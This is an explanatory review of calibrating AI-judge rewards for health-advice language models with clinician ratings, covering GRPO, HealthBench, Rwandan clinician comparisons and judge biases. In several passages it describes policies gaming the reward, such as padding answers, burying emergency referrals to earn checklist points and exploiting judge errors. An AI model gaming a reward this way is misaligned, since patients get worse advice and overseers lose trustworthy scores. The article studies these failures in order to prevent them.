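# Using human evaluation scores to calibrate AI-feedback rewards in health and other high-stakes fields

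## How AI feedback becomes a reward and what calibrating it means

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using another language model's judgements of its answers. The model in training, called the policy, writes answers. An AI judge scores or compares them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers the judge rates highly become more likely. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the answers, which is slow and expensive. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the price of a smaller contract for human preference data at about half a million dollars. In medicine, people qualified to judge the answers are also scarce. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) note in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that one vendor's software drafts notes for more than a million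 patient encounters a week. Clinicians cannot read text at that rate. Calibration means bringing the AI judge's scores into agreement with human judgement, usually with the help of a small set of answers that people have also rated, called a human-labelled set.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of models trained to give health advice, compares two models' replies to the prompt "My baby has a fever." One reply was 10,890 characters long and the other 5,277. Physicians had written two criteria for this prompt. The first was that the reply should recommend seeking care with the right urgency, without burying the referral in other text. The second was that it should either ask for the facts that decide whether this is an emergency or give advice for each likely case. A language model applying these criteria judged that the long reply met neither and the short one met both.

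Now suppose a different AI judge compares the two answers using a thirty-item checklist, giving points for each item an answer mentions, such as fluids, doses, thermometers, and warning signs. The long answer gets more points and wins. This is a plausible assumption, because the long answer came from a policy that was trained with a similar checklist total as its reward.

A physician shown the pair could correct the verdict, but training uses many thousands of AI verdicts, and physicians will see only a few hundred. Whether a few hundred expert ratings can repair the resulting reward depends on what is wrong with it and where in the process the ratings are used.

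### From sampled answers to a trained policy

The policy (the model being trained) first generates two or more answers to each prompt. In the classic setup, an AI judge then compares two answers and picks the better one. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had the judge choose between "1" and "2" and recorded the probability it assigned to each, so a label could be 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other instead of only the judge's choice.

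Developers next fit a reward model, which turns these pairwise labels into a numerical score for any single answer. The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$, it gives the probability that answer $y_w$ beats answer $y_l$ as

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Fitting consists of choosing the rewards that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Only differences enter the formula, so, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, explain, pairwise data can only identify relative rewards. A reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself. Two dangerous answers to the same question still produce a winner.

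The last step updates the policy to earn more reward, with a restraint:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the policy before this stage. The coefficient $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without some restraint, the policy can drift towards text that the reward model overrates, which is a form of reward hacking. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones.

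Lee and colleagues also tried direct RLAIF, which drops the reward model. The judge rates each new answer by assigning a probability to every score from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of those scores, weighted by their probabilities and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. This avoids relying on a reward model that becomes outdated as the policy's answers change. It also has a drawback that matters in medicine. Abou Mrad and colleagues observe that consulting a judge throughout training gives the policy repeated chances to exploit the judge's errors, whereas a fixed set of AI labels leaves a record that someone can audit. Rubric-based training is similar to direct RLAIF, but the judge checks an answer against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, and the total becomes the reward.

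Much of the recent work on rubric rewards updates the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward measured against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Four answers scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.14, which gives advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely. The original GRPO training objective included a KL penalty, but developers can switch it off, and it was off by default in the fever study.

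### What the early comparisons covered

RLAIF became known through tasks that ordinary readers can judge. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used it to make a chatbot less harmful. An AI judge used 16 written principles to produce 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, while people still provided the 135,296 helpfulness labels. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as less harmful than models trained on human labels alone.

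Two years later, Lee and colleagues compared RLAIF directly with RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts and on chatbot dialogue. Human raters preferred the RLAIF summaries to those of the starting model 71% of the time, against 73% for RLHF. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Raters judged 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless, against 76% of RLHF's. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

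These results are solid, but they provide little evidence about health. Almost anyone can tell whether a summary captures a Reddit post. The AI judge agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs, after the team had kept only pairs on which the human rater was confident. People labelling the same dataset agreed with each other 73–77% of the time, so human ratings had little room to improve the judge. Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on human and AI labels together and found no gain over human labels alone. This is limited evidence against calibration, because they pooled two large sets of labels without using the human ones to find where the judge was wrong. They wrote that carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine and law. Their comparison still has no proper clinical equivalent. Among the clinical models trained on judge scores that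 Abou Mrad and colleagues reviewed, no study prospectively compared judge-made with clinician-made training labels on clinical measures independent of the judge.

### Three faults that "calibration" covers

People use the word "calibration" for repairs to quite different faults, and a method that cures one can leave another untouched.

The mildest problem is a wrong scale. A judge that gives a score of 0.9 to answers that clinicians accept 70% of the time is miscalibrated in the strict statistical sense, even if it ranks every answer correctly. The harm this does depends on the training method. Bai and colleagues found that when their judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Under Bradley–Terry, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6, and a label of 0.6 to a gap of only 0.4. Clamping the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 improved the policy's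 behaviour, which had been more extreme without clamping.

In GRPO, adding a constant to every score in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *SetGRPO* on recorded groups of answers, where four such transformations left the updates unchanged up to numerical error. A team could therefore use its clinicians' time to make a linear correction to the judge's scores and end up with the same policy.

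Unevenly stretched scores do matter, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores. If seven answers score 0.70 and one scores 0.71, the top answer's advantage is about 2.6, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation models, describes the same effect with votes. In its worst case, a hit on an item that one person in 40 named can earn as much as a hit on an item that all 40 named.

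Systematic bias is more serious because it makes the ranking itself wrong. The judge consistently gives higher scores to answers that are long, sound confident, or come from its own model family. Some biases can be corrected without human ratings. Lee and colleagues found that their smallest judge chose the same position, first or second, in 56% of pairs even after they swapped the answers, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. A preference for a certain kind of answer is harder to remove. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examines self-preference in medical evaluation by holding an answer fixed and changing only the judge. This can expose a disagreement between judges but cannot show which judge a physician would agree with. Rescaling doesn't help either, because stretching or squeezing the scale keeps the answers in the same order, so the long fever answer still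 ranks first.

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still miss an error if the rubric has no criterion for it. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an AI scribe whose note leaves out that the doctor told the patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returned. If the judge's rubric has no item on follow-up instructions, the note can pass. Clinicians who fill in the same rubric will agree with the judge, so the agreement statistics will look excellent despite the omission. Abou Mrad and colleagues write that calibration "cannot supply a criterion the rubric omits." The fever checklists had a similar gap, since no item counted against burying the referral.

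Switching to a different human signal does not necessarily fill the gap. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), based on 26,804 blinded comparisons by clinicians, finds that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to which answer is safe. A human-centred readability score, which some advocate as a calibration signal, could likewise correct only for what readability covers.

### Why more AI labels do not remove bias

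Judges also make random errors, so the same judge can score the same answer differently on two occasions. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models a judge's score in a GRPO group as the true reward plus independent noise. Under that model, if a group has eight answers and the noise is as large as the real spread in quality, an answer that is truly one standard deviation better than average will get a negative advantage about one time in seven. Training will then push the policy away from that answer. An error in one score also shifts every other answer's advantage, because the whole group shares one mean and one standard deviation.

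Still, random errors tend to cancel over many groups, while bias accumulates. Suppose clinicians would prefer the shorter of two answers in 60% of pairs, but an AI judge biased toward longer answers picks it in 45%. The table gives the expected result from each source of labels, with a 95% margin of error.

| Labels | Share preferring the shorter answer | Distance from the clinicians' 60% |
|---|---|---|
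| 100 from the AI judge | 45% ± 10 points | 15 points |
| 10,000 from the AI judge | 45% ± 1 point | 15 points |
| 1,000,000 from the AI judge | 45% ± 0.1 point | 15 points |
| 300 from clinicians | 60% ± 5.5 points | 0 |

A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to ten thousand AI labels would score shorter answers 0.2 below longer ones, with little apparent uncertainty, when they should score 0.4 above. The policy would then learn to pad its answers. Adding other judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. In one paediatric evaluation that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, AI judges agreed with each other more than they did with physicians.

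The bottom row gives reason to hope that a small human-labelled set can work. Three hundred ratings are enough to detect a bias of 15 points and measure it roughly, but only as an average over all questions. If the judge favours length in questions about fever and brevity in questions about medication, the team needs a separate estimate for each kind of question. Dividing 300 ratings among ten kinds leaves 30 for each and a margin of error of about 18 points, which is larger than the bias. All of this also assumes that the clinicians agree on which answer is better, which they often don't.

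### Where human scores can enter

Human judgement can come in at five points, roughly in the order of the pipeline:

1. The criteria. Clinicians write or revise the rubric before any scoring starts. This is the most direct cure for a missing criterion, though a judge may still apply the new item badly.
2. The labels. People mark some of the cases themselves, ideally those on which the judge is least reliable, and their labels replace the judge's.
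3. The score adjustment. A team fits a correction that maps the judge's scores onto human ones. To touch bias, the correction has to use something besides the score, such as the answer's length or topic.
4. The training loss. The team keeps the AI labels but estimates their average error on the cases that people also rated, and subtracts it from the quantity that training minimises.
5. The decision to stop or release. People rate the trained policy's own answers, and those ratings decide whether training continues and whether anyone gets to use the model.

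Ratings at the fifth point do not change the reward, but they can reveal a fault that remains after every earlier repair, including one that nobody thought to put in the rubric. They must be separate from the ratings used earlier. Abou Mrad and colleagues want the final comparison run on sealed cases that played no part in development, and they warn that a sealed set stops being independent once its results begin to guide revisions. A team with 300 expert ratings therefore has to hold some back and cannot use all 300 to adjust the reward.

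## Where AI judges depart from clinicians

Published comparisons of AI judges with clinicians range from near-perfect agreement to none beyond chance. Much of that spread comes from the task, since judges do well on narrow questions about what an answer contains but badly at identifying what it leaves out. The choice of statistic also matters, because a judge can match clinicians' average score and still rate the wrong answer higher.

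### HealthBench and its grader

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test chatbots' answers to health questions, and many later studies reuse its criteria or its grader. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion has a point value, which can be negative, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. The grader, GPT-4.1, checks the reply against one criterion at a time. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. If the criteria are worth +10, +5 and −8, a reply that meets the +10 and the −8 earns 2 of 15 points, or 13%.

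*GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, criticizes HealthBench's weights because people set them without a stated rationale or a link to medical evidence. The weights may matter less than the choice of criteria. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored HealthBench's ideal answers with and without the weights, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.993. But they left out the negative criteria, where weights could make the most difference because dangerous advice can carry a large penalty.

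To check the grader, OpenAI used 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across conversations, such as one on emergency referral. Two to five physicians judged whether a reply met a criterion in each of 29,511 cases, giving 60,896 labels. The main statistic is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. Each F1 score combines how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict with the share of true cases it finds. Random guessing that matches how often each verdict occurs scores about 0.5, and perfect agreement scores 1.

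GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes as close to the agreement between physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written health summaries, repeated the test on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. Newer open models do about as well. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for the physicians.

An AI judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other can still make most of its errors on one kind of reply. Suppose each case has a right label and a wrong one, and each physician picks the right one 85% of the time, with errors scattered at random. Two physicians will then agree on 74.5% of cases (0.85² + 0.15²). An AI judge that is also right 85% of the time will agree with a physician at the same rate, whether its errors are scattered at random or all fall on replies that bury the referral. Only the concentrated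 errors would teach the policy to bury the referral.

The validation also covers only the consensus criteria, and most HealthBench criteria are specific to a single conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* applied 41,180 criteria, 85% of which were conversation-specific. Scores also don't carry over from one grader to another. *MeditronFO* graded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with its own grader, and the model scored 6.4 points below OpenAI's published figure on the consensus criteria but above the published figures on the full benchmark and its hard subset. Because the gap changes direction, no single constant can convert one grader's scores into the other's.

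A later version, *HealthBench Professional*, uses conversations that physicians wrote with a ChatGPT product for clinicians. Three or more physicians write and adjudicate each rubric over three phases, which should catch more missing or badly worded criteria before grading begins.

### Local clinicians in Rwanda

HealthBench breaks quality into specific yes-or-no questions. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used broad ratings, from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, and the AI judges did much worse. Five language models and local clinicians wrote about 3,000 answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. Six general practitioners from a district hospital rated the answers in English or Kinyarwanda, working in pairs and discussing any gap of more than one point. Five AI judges received the same rubric, with four scored examples.

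The team counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was at least 95% likely to lie within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude 4.1 Opus met this standard on four of the eleven criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two at most, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. A jury of judges with weights fitted to the clinicians' scores met the standard on five criteria, compared with one for a plain average of all five judges.

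Every judge failed at scoring answers for potential demographic bias. Virtually all of them gave every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians marked some answers down. Adding AI labels or judges cannot fix this, because a criterion on which every answer gets the same score has no influence on which answer training favours. Any pressure against demographic bias would therefore have to come from people.

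The AI judges were cheap and consistent. The most expensive cost about 12 cents per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician. The study measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.90 between repeated runs of the same judge, 0.53 between different AI judges, 0.32 between clinicians even after their discussions, and only 0.22 between AI judges and clinicians. As in the paediatric evaluation, the judges agreed with each other more than with clinicians, so their consistency does not prove that they are accurate.

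The judges were 2025 models with a simple prompt, and the researchers think that adding Rwandan guidelines and local context might narrow the gap. They partly attribute the contrast with HealthBench to the rubric, because a question like "Does the answer give the dose?" leaves less room for interpretation than a rating for understanding of local context. But four of the five judges' scores also moved further from the clinicians' scores when the answers were in Kinyarwanda, and a better rubric alone may not fix that.

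### What the reviews found

Across the wider literature, AI judges look better. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and pooled the three most common statistics. Median raw agreement with experts was 83% (13 studies), median kappa was 0.78 (10 studies) and median correlation was 0.69 (13 studies). Each median therefore covers less than a tenth of the reviewed studies. The choice of reference can also change the result greatly. One judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

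*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies, of which 13 involved no human experts and the rest used a median of three. Agreement between AI judges and clinicians was 0.82–0.93 for structured documentation tasks and 0.47–0.71 for complex reasoning, where clinicians often disagree with each other too.

*SycoEval-EM* (2026) gave two physicians and a panel of AI judges the narrow task of deciding whether a chatbot had given in to a simulated emergency patient. Kappa between the AI panel and each physician was 0.94–0.96, as high as between the physicians. Yet the panel never used the label "avoidance", which the physicians gave to 5% and 11% of the 95 conversations. *TAF-MED* (2026) found a similar gap in responses to requests for help with self-treatment. GPT-4o matched the physicians' final labels on 94.3%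 of 1,200 responses, but its F1 on the 48 borderline responses was only 0.58.

High overall agreement can hide a complete failure on rare cases, as Abou Mrad and colleagues show with a constructed example. A judge reviews 100 notes, misses five unsafe ones and raises five false alarms:

| | Unsafe notes common | Unsafe notes rare |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that clinicians call unsafe | 50 | 5 |
| Agreement with clinicians | 90% | 90% |
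| Unsafe notes caught | 90% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In one reported case from paediatric decision support, AI judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. But when asked for a pass or fail, the judges passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

### Same verdict, different reasons

DeLucia and colleagues tested whether AI judges can detect when an answer to a patient leaves out something important. Their first dataset, MedExpert, has 540 answers on prenatal care and young adults' mental health, in which clinicians had marked each omission and how much harm it could do. The second has 1,281 HealthBench conversations. Three models (Llama 3.3-70B, the medically trained OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini) scored the answers with a three-point scale, a five-point scale and a checklist specific to each question.

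The main measure was AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Random scoring would give 0.5. On MedExpert, the judges' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56. On HealthBench, the highest was 0.66, and medical training gave OpenBioLLM no advantage. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read over 90% of all answers.

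Like rescaling, giving the judges examples improved the agreement figures but not the ranking. Llama's F1 for finding incomplete HealthBench answers on the five-point scale rose from 0.42 to 0.75, but its AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64. It labeled more answers incomplete without getting any better at distinguishing them from complete ones.

The team also compared the reasons for each verdict. When the judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time, and in 30.2% of cases their reasons had nothing in common. For a question about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge wanted warning signs and conditions such as preeclampsia. A policy trained on that judge's feedback would add the material on preeclampsia but not the warning about falling weights.

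Two design choices weaken these results. The "clinician" verdicts on HealthBench came from GPT-4.1, which applied physicians' criteria to the ideal answers, and GPT-5 Mini matched the reasons. The MedExpert verdicts did come from clinicians, and the judges did worse there. The judges were also small or old by late-2026 standards, so stronger models may do better.

AI judges also struggled with omissions in a test of eight judge designs on clinical notes, cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues. The judges detected added or altered content well, but could barely distinguish an intact note from the same note with a fact removed. Checking every fact in the transcript against the note partly corrected this weakness. A judge may also lack the evidence it needs. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) inserted errors into 416 records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks.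 Judges that saw only the final answer could not detect errors that left it unchanged, and they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct records. They distinguished correct from incorrect records considerably better when they saw the full record of the agent's steps.

### The known biases, and which have health data

Research on general chatbots has documented several biases in AI judges, but few health studies test for them. Of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, three tested for position bias, two for self-preference, one for length bias and one for demographic bias. None tested whether judges distinguish minor errors from life-threatening ones.

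**Length.** In the Rwanda study, the odds of a higher rating from clinicians rose by a factor of 1.20 for each standard deviation of extra length. The factor was the same for GPT-5 and slightly lower for MedGemma (1.11), but it was 1.98 for GPT-OSS, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini. All five models had been prompted to ignore length.

Long answers can also win without any bias in the judge, simply because they have room to meet more criteria. *HealthBench Professional* therefore adjusts its scores:

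$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

Here $s$ is the score as a fraction, $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters and $c$ is 0.0000294, so an answer loses 2.9 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) deducts more, 7.8 points per 1,000 characters, on HealthBench's hard subset. KMed-31B's answers there averaged about 4,100 characters, and it scored 16 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers averaged 1,700. Those lengths imply that KMed-31B would have been about three points ahead without the adjustment. A flat penalty is crude because some answers need to be long, but leaving it out can reverse a ranking.

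**Position bias.** Three studies out of 49 are thin evidence on how often judges of health answers favour an answer because they see it first or second. Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, controls for this bias, and it doesn't arise when a judge scores answers one at a time.

Some AI judges favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested twelve judges on HealthBench. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overscored its own answers by more than 4 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by nearly 11, while the Llama models showed no such preference. The bias was stronger on negative criteria and on topics such as communication and emergency referral. The reference was a vote of five AI judges, so these figures measure how far judges departed from other models, not from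 physicians. In Rwanda, where people supplied the reference, Gemini favoured answers from its own model family with an odds ratio of 1.66, while clinicians favoured answers written by clinicians with an odds ratio of 2.65.

The effect of a judge's self-preference on training depends on which models wrote the answers. In GRPO, every answer in a group comes from the same policy, so an equal bonus for all of them cancels out. The bonus remains when a team builds preference pairs from different models or uses the judge to choose between finished models.

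AI judges often pass answers that clinicians would fail. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) evaluated whether answers expressed appropriate uncertainty. On a sample of 50 items, all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of the two clinicians. When approval from at least two judges was enough to pass an answer, 16 answers passed that this clinician had rejected. Requiring approval from all four cut that number by about half.

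But AI judges are not always lenient. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that an AI jury scored clinical safety 0.95 points lower than clinicians did, and GPT-5 also scored harshly in Rwanda. The judge's instructions can matter as much as the model. In an audit of AI scribes that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, changing only the instruction raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Any correction for leniency therefore applies only to the model and prompt it was measured on.

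### Which kind of agreement training uses

A study can ask whether a judge gives the right score on average, whether it decides each criterion as a clinician would, or whether it prefers the same answer when there are two to choose from. Training on preference pairs uses the judge's choice between answers directly, and GRPO compares each answer with others to the same prompt. Suppose clinicians and two AI judges score four answers to one question:

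| | Clinicians | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Answer 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Answer 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| GRPO advantage of answer 1 | +1.34 | +1.34 | −1.34 |

Judge A's scores are far too low and would fail any test of average agreement, but they produce exactly the same policy updates as the clinicians' scores would. Judge B trains the policy to prefer responses that clinicians scored lower, even though its average score matches theirs perfectly.

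In the Rwanda results, Claude's average ratings were closest to the clinicians', but longer answers raised its ratings much more than theirs. GPT-5 was harsh on most criteria, but length affected its ratings no more than the clinicians'. If its harshness is roughly even across answers, GPT-5 could be the better source of rewards. Counting the criteria on which each model's ratings were equivalent to the clinicians' isn't enough to tell which is better.

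Agreement on single criteria is a more relevant measure for training, but still an indirect one, because the effect of a judge's errors depends on which answers they affect. Wrongly passing every answer in a group on one criterion doesn't change the order of the total scores, but wrongly passing only the long answers can, and the change can be larger when the criterion carries many points.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey mostly about mathematics and code, give a formula for pass/fail rewards. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of bad answers that the judge passes and $\rho^-$ the share of good answers that it fails. If errors depend only on whether an answer is good, the average reward for good answers exceeds that for bad ones by

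$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

At $J = 1$ the judge separates good answers from bad perfectly, and at $J = 0$ its verdicts carry no information. The paediatric judges passed 89–100% of unsafe answers, so their $J$ would be between 0 and 0.11 even if they never failed a safe answer.

A correlation over a whole dataset can also overstate a judge's ability to compare answers. Some questions are easy, and almost every answer to them is good. If a judge scores answers to easy questions higher than answers to hard ones, its scores will correlate well with clinicians' scores even if it cannot identify the better of two answers to the same question.

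There is little direct evidence on how often AI judges and experts agree when comparing pairs, and it is not encouraging, given that choosing at random would produce 50% agreement. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which replacing an expert panel with one open-weight judge changed the preferred text in 41.7% of comparisons, so the two agreed on about 58%. In Rwanda, the rank correlation between AI judges and clinicians (Kendall's tau) averaged 0.24, which means they put about 62% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. DeLucia and colleagues' AUCs, which are also pairwise probabilities, are at most 0.66.

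Agreement between clinicians is also low. By the same calculation, two Rwandan clinicians ordered about 69% of pairs the same way, so on that task a judge that perfectly imitated one clinician would gain only about seven percentage points over the average AI judge. The Rwanda and completeness figures also include comparisons between answers to different questions or from different models. Answers from one policy to the same prompt will usually be more alike, and so are probably harder to rank.

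## Choosing what people rate, who rates and which cases they see

A team using human ratings to correct an AI judge has to decide what to ask, whom to ask and which answers to show them. Each decision limits which errors the ratings can reveal. A patient who finds an answer clear, for example, may not know that it leaves out a warning.

### A readability score as the human signal

*Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation* (İlgen and Hattab, 2025) proposes a score for health information that software has rewritten in simpler language. The score would combine automated measurements with readers' ratings and help calibrate RLAIF in health. Developers often check such rewrites with formulas like the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which depends only on words per sentence and syllables per word. A leaflet can therefore score well and still sound cold or leave readers unsure what to do.

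Their Human-Centered Readability Score has five dimensions:

| Dimension | What software measures | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Readability formulas, jargon | Ratings of ease of reading, or answers to a comprehension quiz |
| Trustworthiness | Named sources, institutional language | Ratings of credibility and transparency |
| Tone | Politeness, sentiment, empathy | Whether the message feels respectful and supportive |
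| Cultural relevance | Names, idioms, similarity to texts from the readers' culture | Whether the text feels familiar and inclusive |
| Actionability | Instructions, times, places | Whether the reader knows what to do next |

For tone, the formula is

$$\text{Tone} = \alpha_1 P + \alpha_2 S + \alpha_3 E + \beta H$$

where $P$, $S$ and $E$ are the software's scores for politeness, sentiment and empathy, and $H$ is a human rating. A team would choose the weights that best match readers' perceptions. Cultural relevance and actionability have similar formulas, but the paper gives none for clarity, trustworthiness or the overall score.

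The proposal also includes a feedback loop in which readers rate sentences in surveys of five to ten minutes, then patients, clinicians and other experts meet to review the results and revise the criteria and weights. For a vaccine leaflet, patients might rate clarity and trust with sliders while health professionals use the results to improve the guidance on actionability. İlgen and Hattab suggest the score could serve as "a calibration signal for RLAIF-based training" in sensitive fields.

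They have not tested this. Their paper sets out a protocol without a pilot study, and they call the weights conceptual. A team that wanted the score to change a reward would have to settle several things first:

- **The human term.** Training produces new answers continually, and nobody has rated them, so $H$ is missing exactly when the algorithm needs a reward. The team would have to train a model to predict $H$, or use the ratings only to adjust the judge.
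- **The scale.** If $H$ runs from 1 to 5 and the software's scores run from 0 to 1, equal weights would make one point on the human scale count as much as a classifier's entire range.
- **The weights.** Fitting the tone formula to the same ratings that supply $H$ would put all the weight on $H$. The team would need ratings from other readers to learn what the software's scores add.
- **The frequency.** The policy's style changes during training, so ratings of its early answers may not apply to later ones.
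- **The point of entry.** Readers' scores could change the criteria, the judge's scores or the release decision, and "calibration signal" could mean any of these.

The score also doesn't measure medical correctness. A leaflet that states the wrong dose clearly and politely, with an obvious next step, could do well on all five dimensions. The readability score would therefore have to be one part of a larger reward, and the team would need to decide whether clarity can offset a clinical error and, if so, by how much.

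### What each kind of rating can correct

The table shows what a team learns from each format, using the long answer to "My baby has a fever" that made its advice on seeking care hard to find. The responses in the table are invented.

| Format | A clinician's response | What it can correct | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Prefers the short answer | The order of the two answers | Whether either answer is acceptable |
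| Numerical rating | 2 out of 5 | The order and the level of the judge's scores | What is wrong with the answer |
| Yes/no criterion | "Is the referral easy to find?" No | The judge's verdict on that criterion | Faults that no criterion covers |
| Written correction | Moves the referral to the first line and cuts the rest by half | A missing criterion | How common or serious the fault is |

Pairwise choices fit directly into a Bradley–Terry reward model, and people often find it easier to compare two things than to score one. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed how much of a budget to spend on such choices in *Labels or Preferences?*. In their setup, two AI models estimate a value, and a person either picks the closer estimate or supplies the true value, which costs more. Suppose the models score an answer 0.4 and 0.6, and a clinician says that 0.6 is closer. The right score could be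 anything above 0.5, so if both models are too harsh, we can't tell from the choice by how much.

Dong and colleagues prove that their estimates go wrong if the share of true values becomes negligible, no matter how many comparisons the team buys. Otherwise, comparisons are worth buying when they provide enough information for their price. The test on real data used politeness ratings of online requests, and the researchers derived the comparisons from existing human scores, so it provides little evidence of how cheaply or accurately clinicians would make them.

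The choice between yes/no questions and numerical scales may matter less than raters' instructions and training. In *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues (2025) tested both at Google on a chatbot that answers questions about users' Fitbit data. They measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Median alpha was 0.28 for yes/no questions and 0.21 for scales, a difference that could be due to chance. Detailed written guidelines raised median alpha from 0.05 to 0.75, and practice tasks with feedback raised it from 0.22 to 0.80.

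The exact gains are uncertain because the training comparison is based on 15 measurements, and raters with guidelines but no training reached 0.75 in one experiment and only 0.22 in the other. Still, it would make sense to spend some of a small budget on instructions and practice before collecting ratings.

Written corrections take the most time, but one correction in an AI judge's prompt can influence many verdicts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used both people and AI models to label preference data, gave its AI labellers nearly the same guideline as its human ones, along with up to eight example pairs and notes on what a good answer to each needed. A clinician's note that the referral should come first could guide thousands of verdicts this way, but it might not guide them well. When DeLucia and colleagues gave judges examples, agreement improved but the judges became no better at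 telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

### What clinicians, patients and lay raters can see

Clinicians can notice a wrong dose or a missing warning that most patients would miss, because nothing in an answer shows what it leaves out. But clinicians cannot tell from the text whether a patient will understand it, since they would probably understand both a simplified version and the original. İlgen and Hattab cite a 2022 experiment by Leroy and colleagues in which simplified health texts raised correct recall from 33% to 59%, with the largest gains among people with less education or limited English.

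Patients can misjudge even clarity, since someone who has misread an instruction may still call it clear. A short quiz avoids this problem by checking what the person understood from the text. Patients can also report obstacles that a clinician may not think of, such as having no way to reach a clinic before Monday.

Lay raters cost less than clinicians and can judge whether an answer is polite and addresses the question. How well they can stand in for patients depends on how similar the two groups are. Winslow and colleagues' 18 generalist raters were aged 20 to 40 and all had at least a bachelor's degree, so they may easily follow a leaflet that would confuse a patient with limited health literacy.

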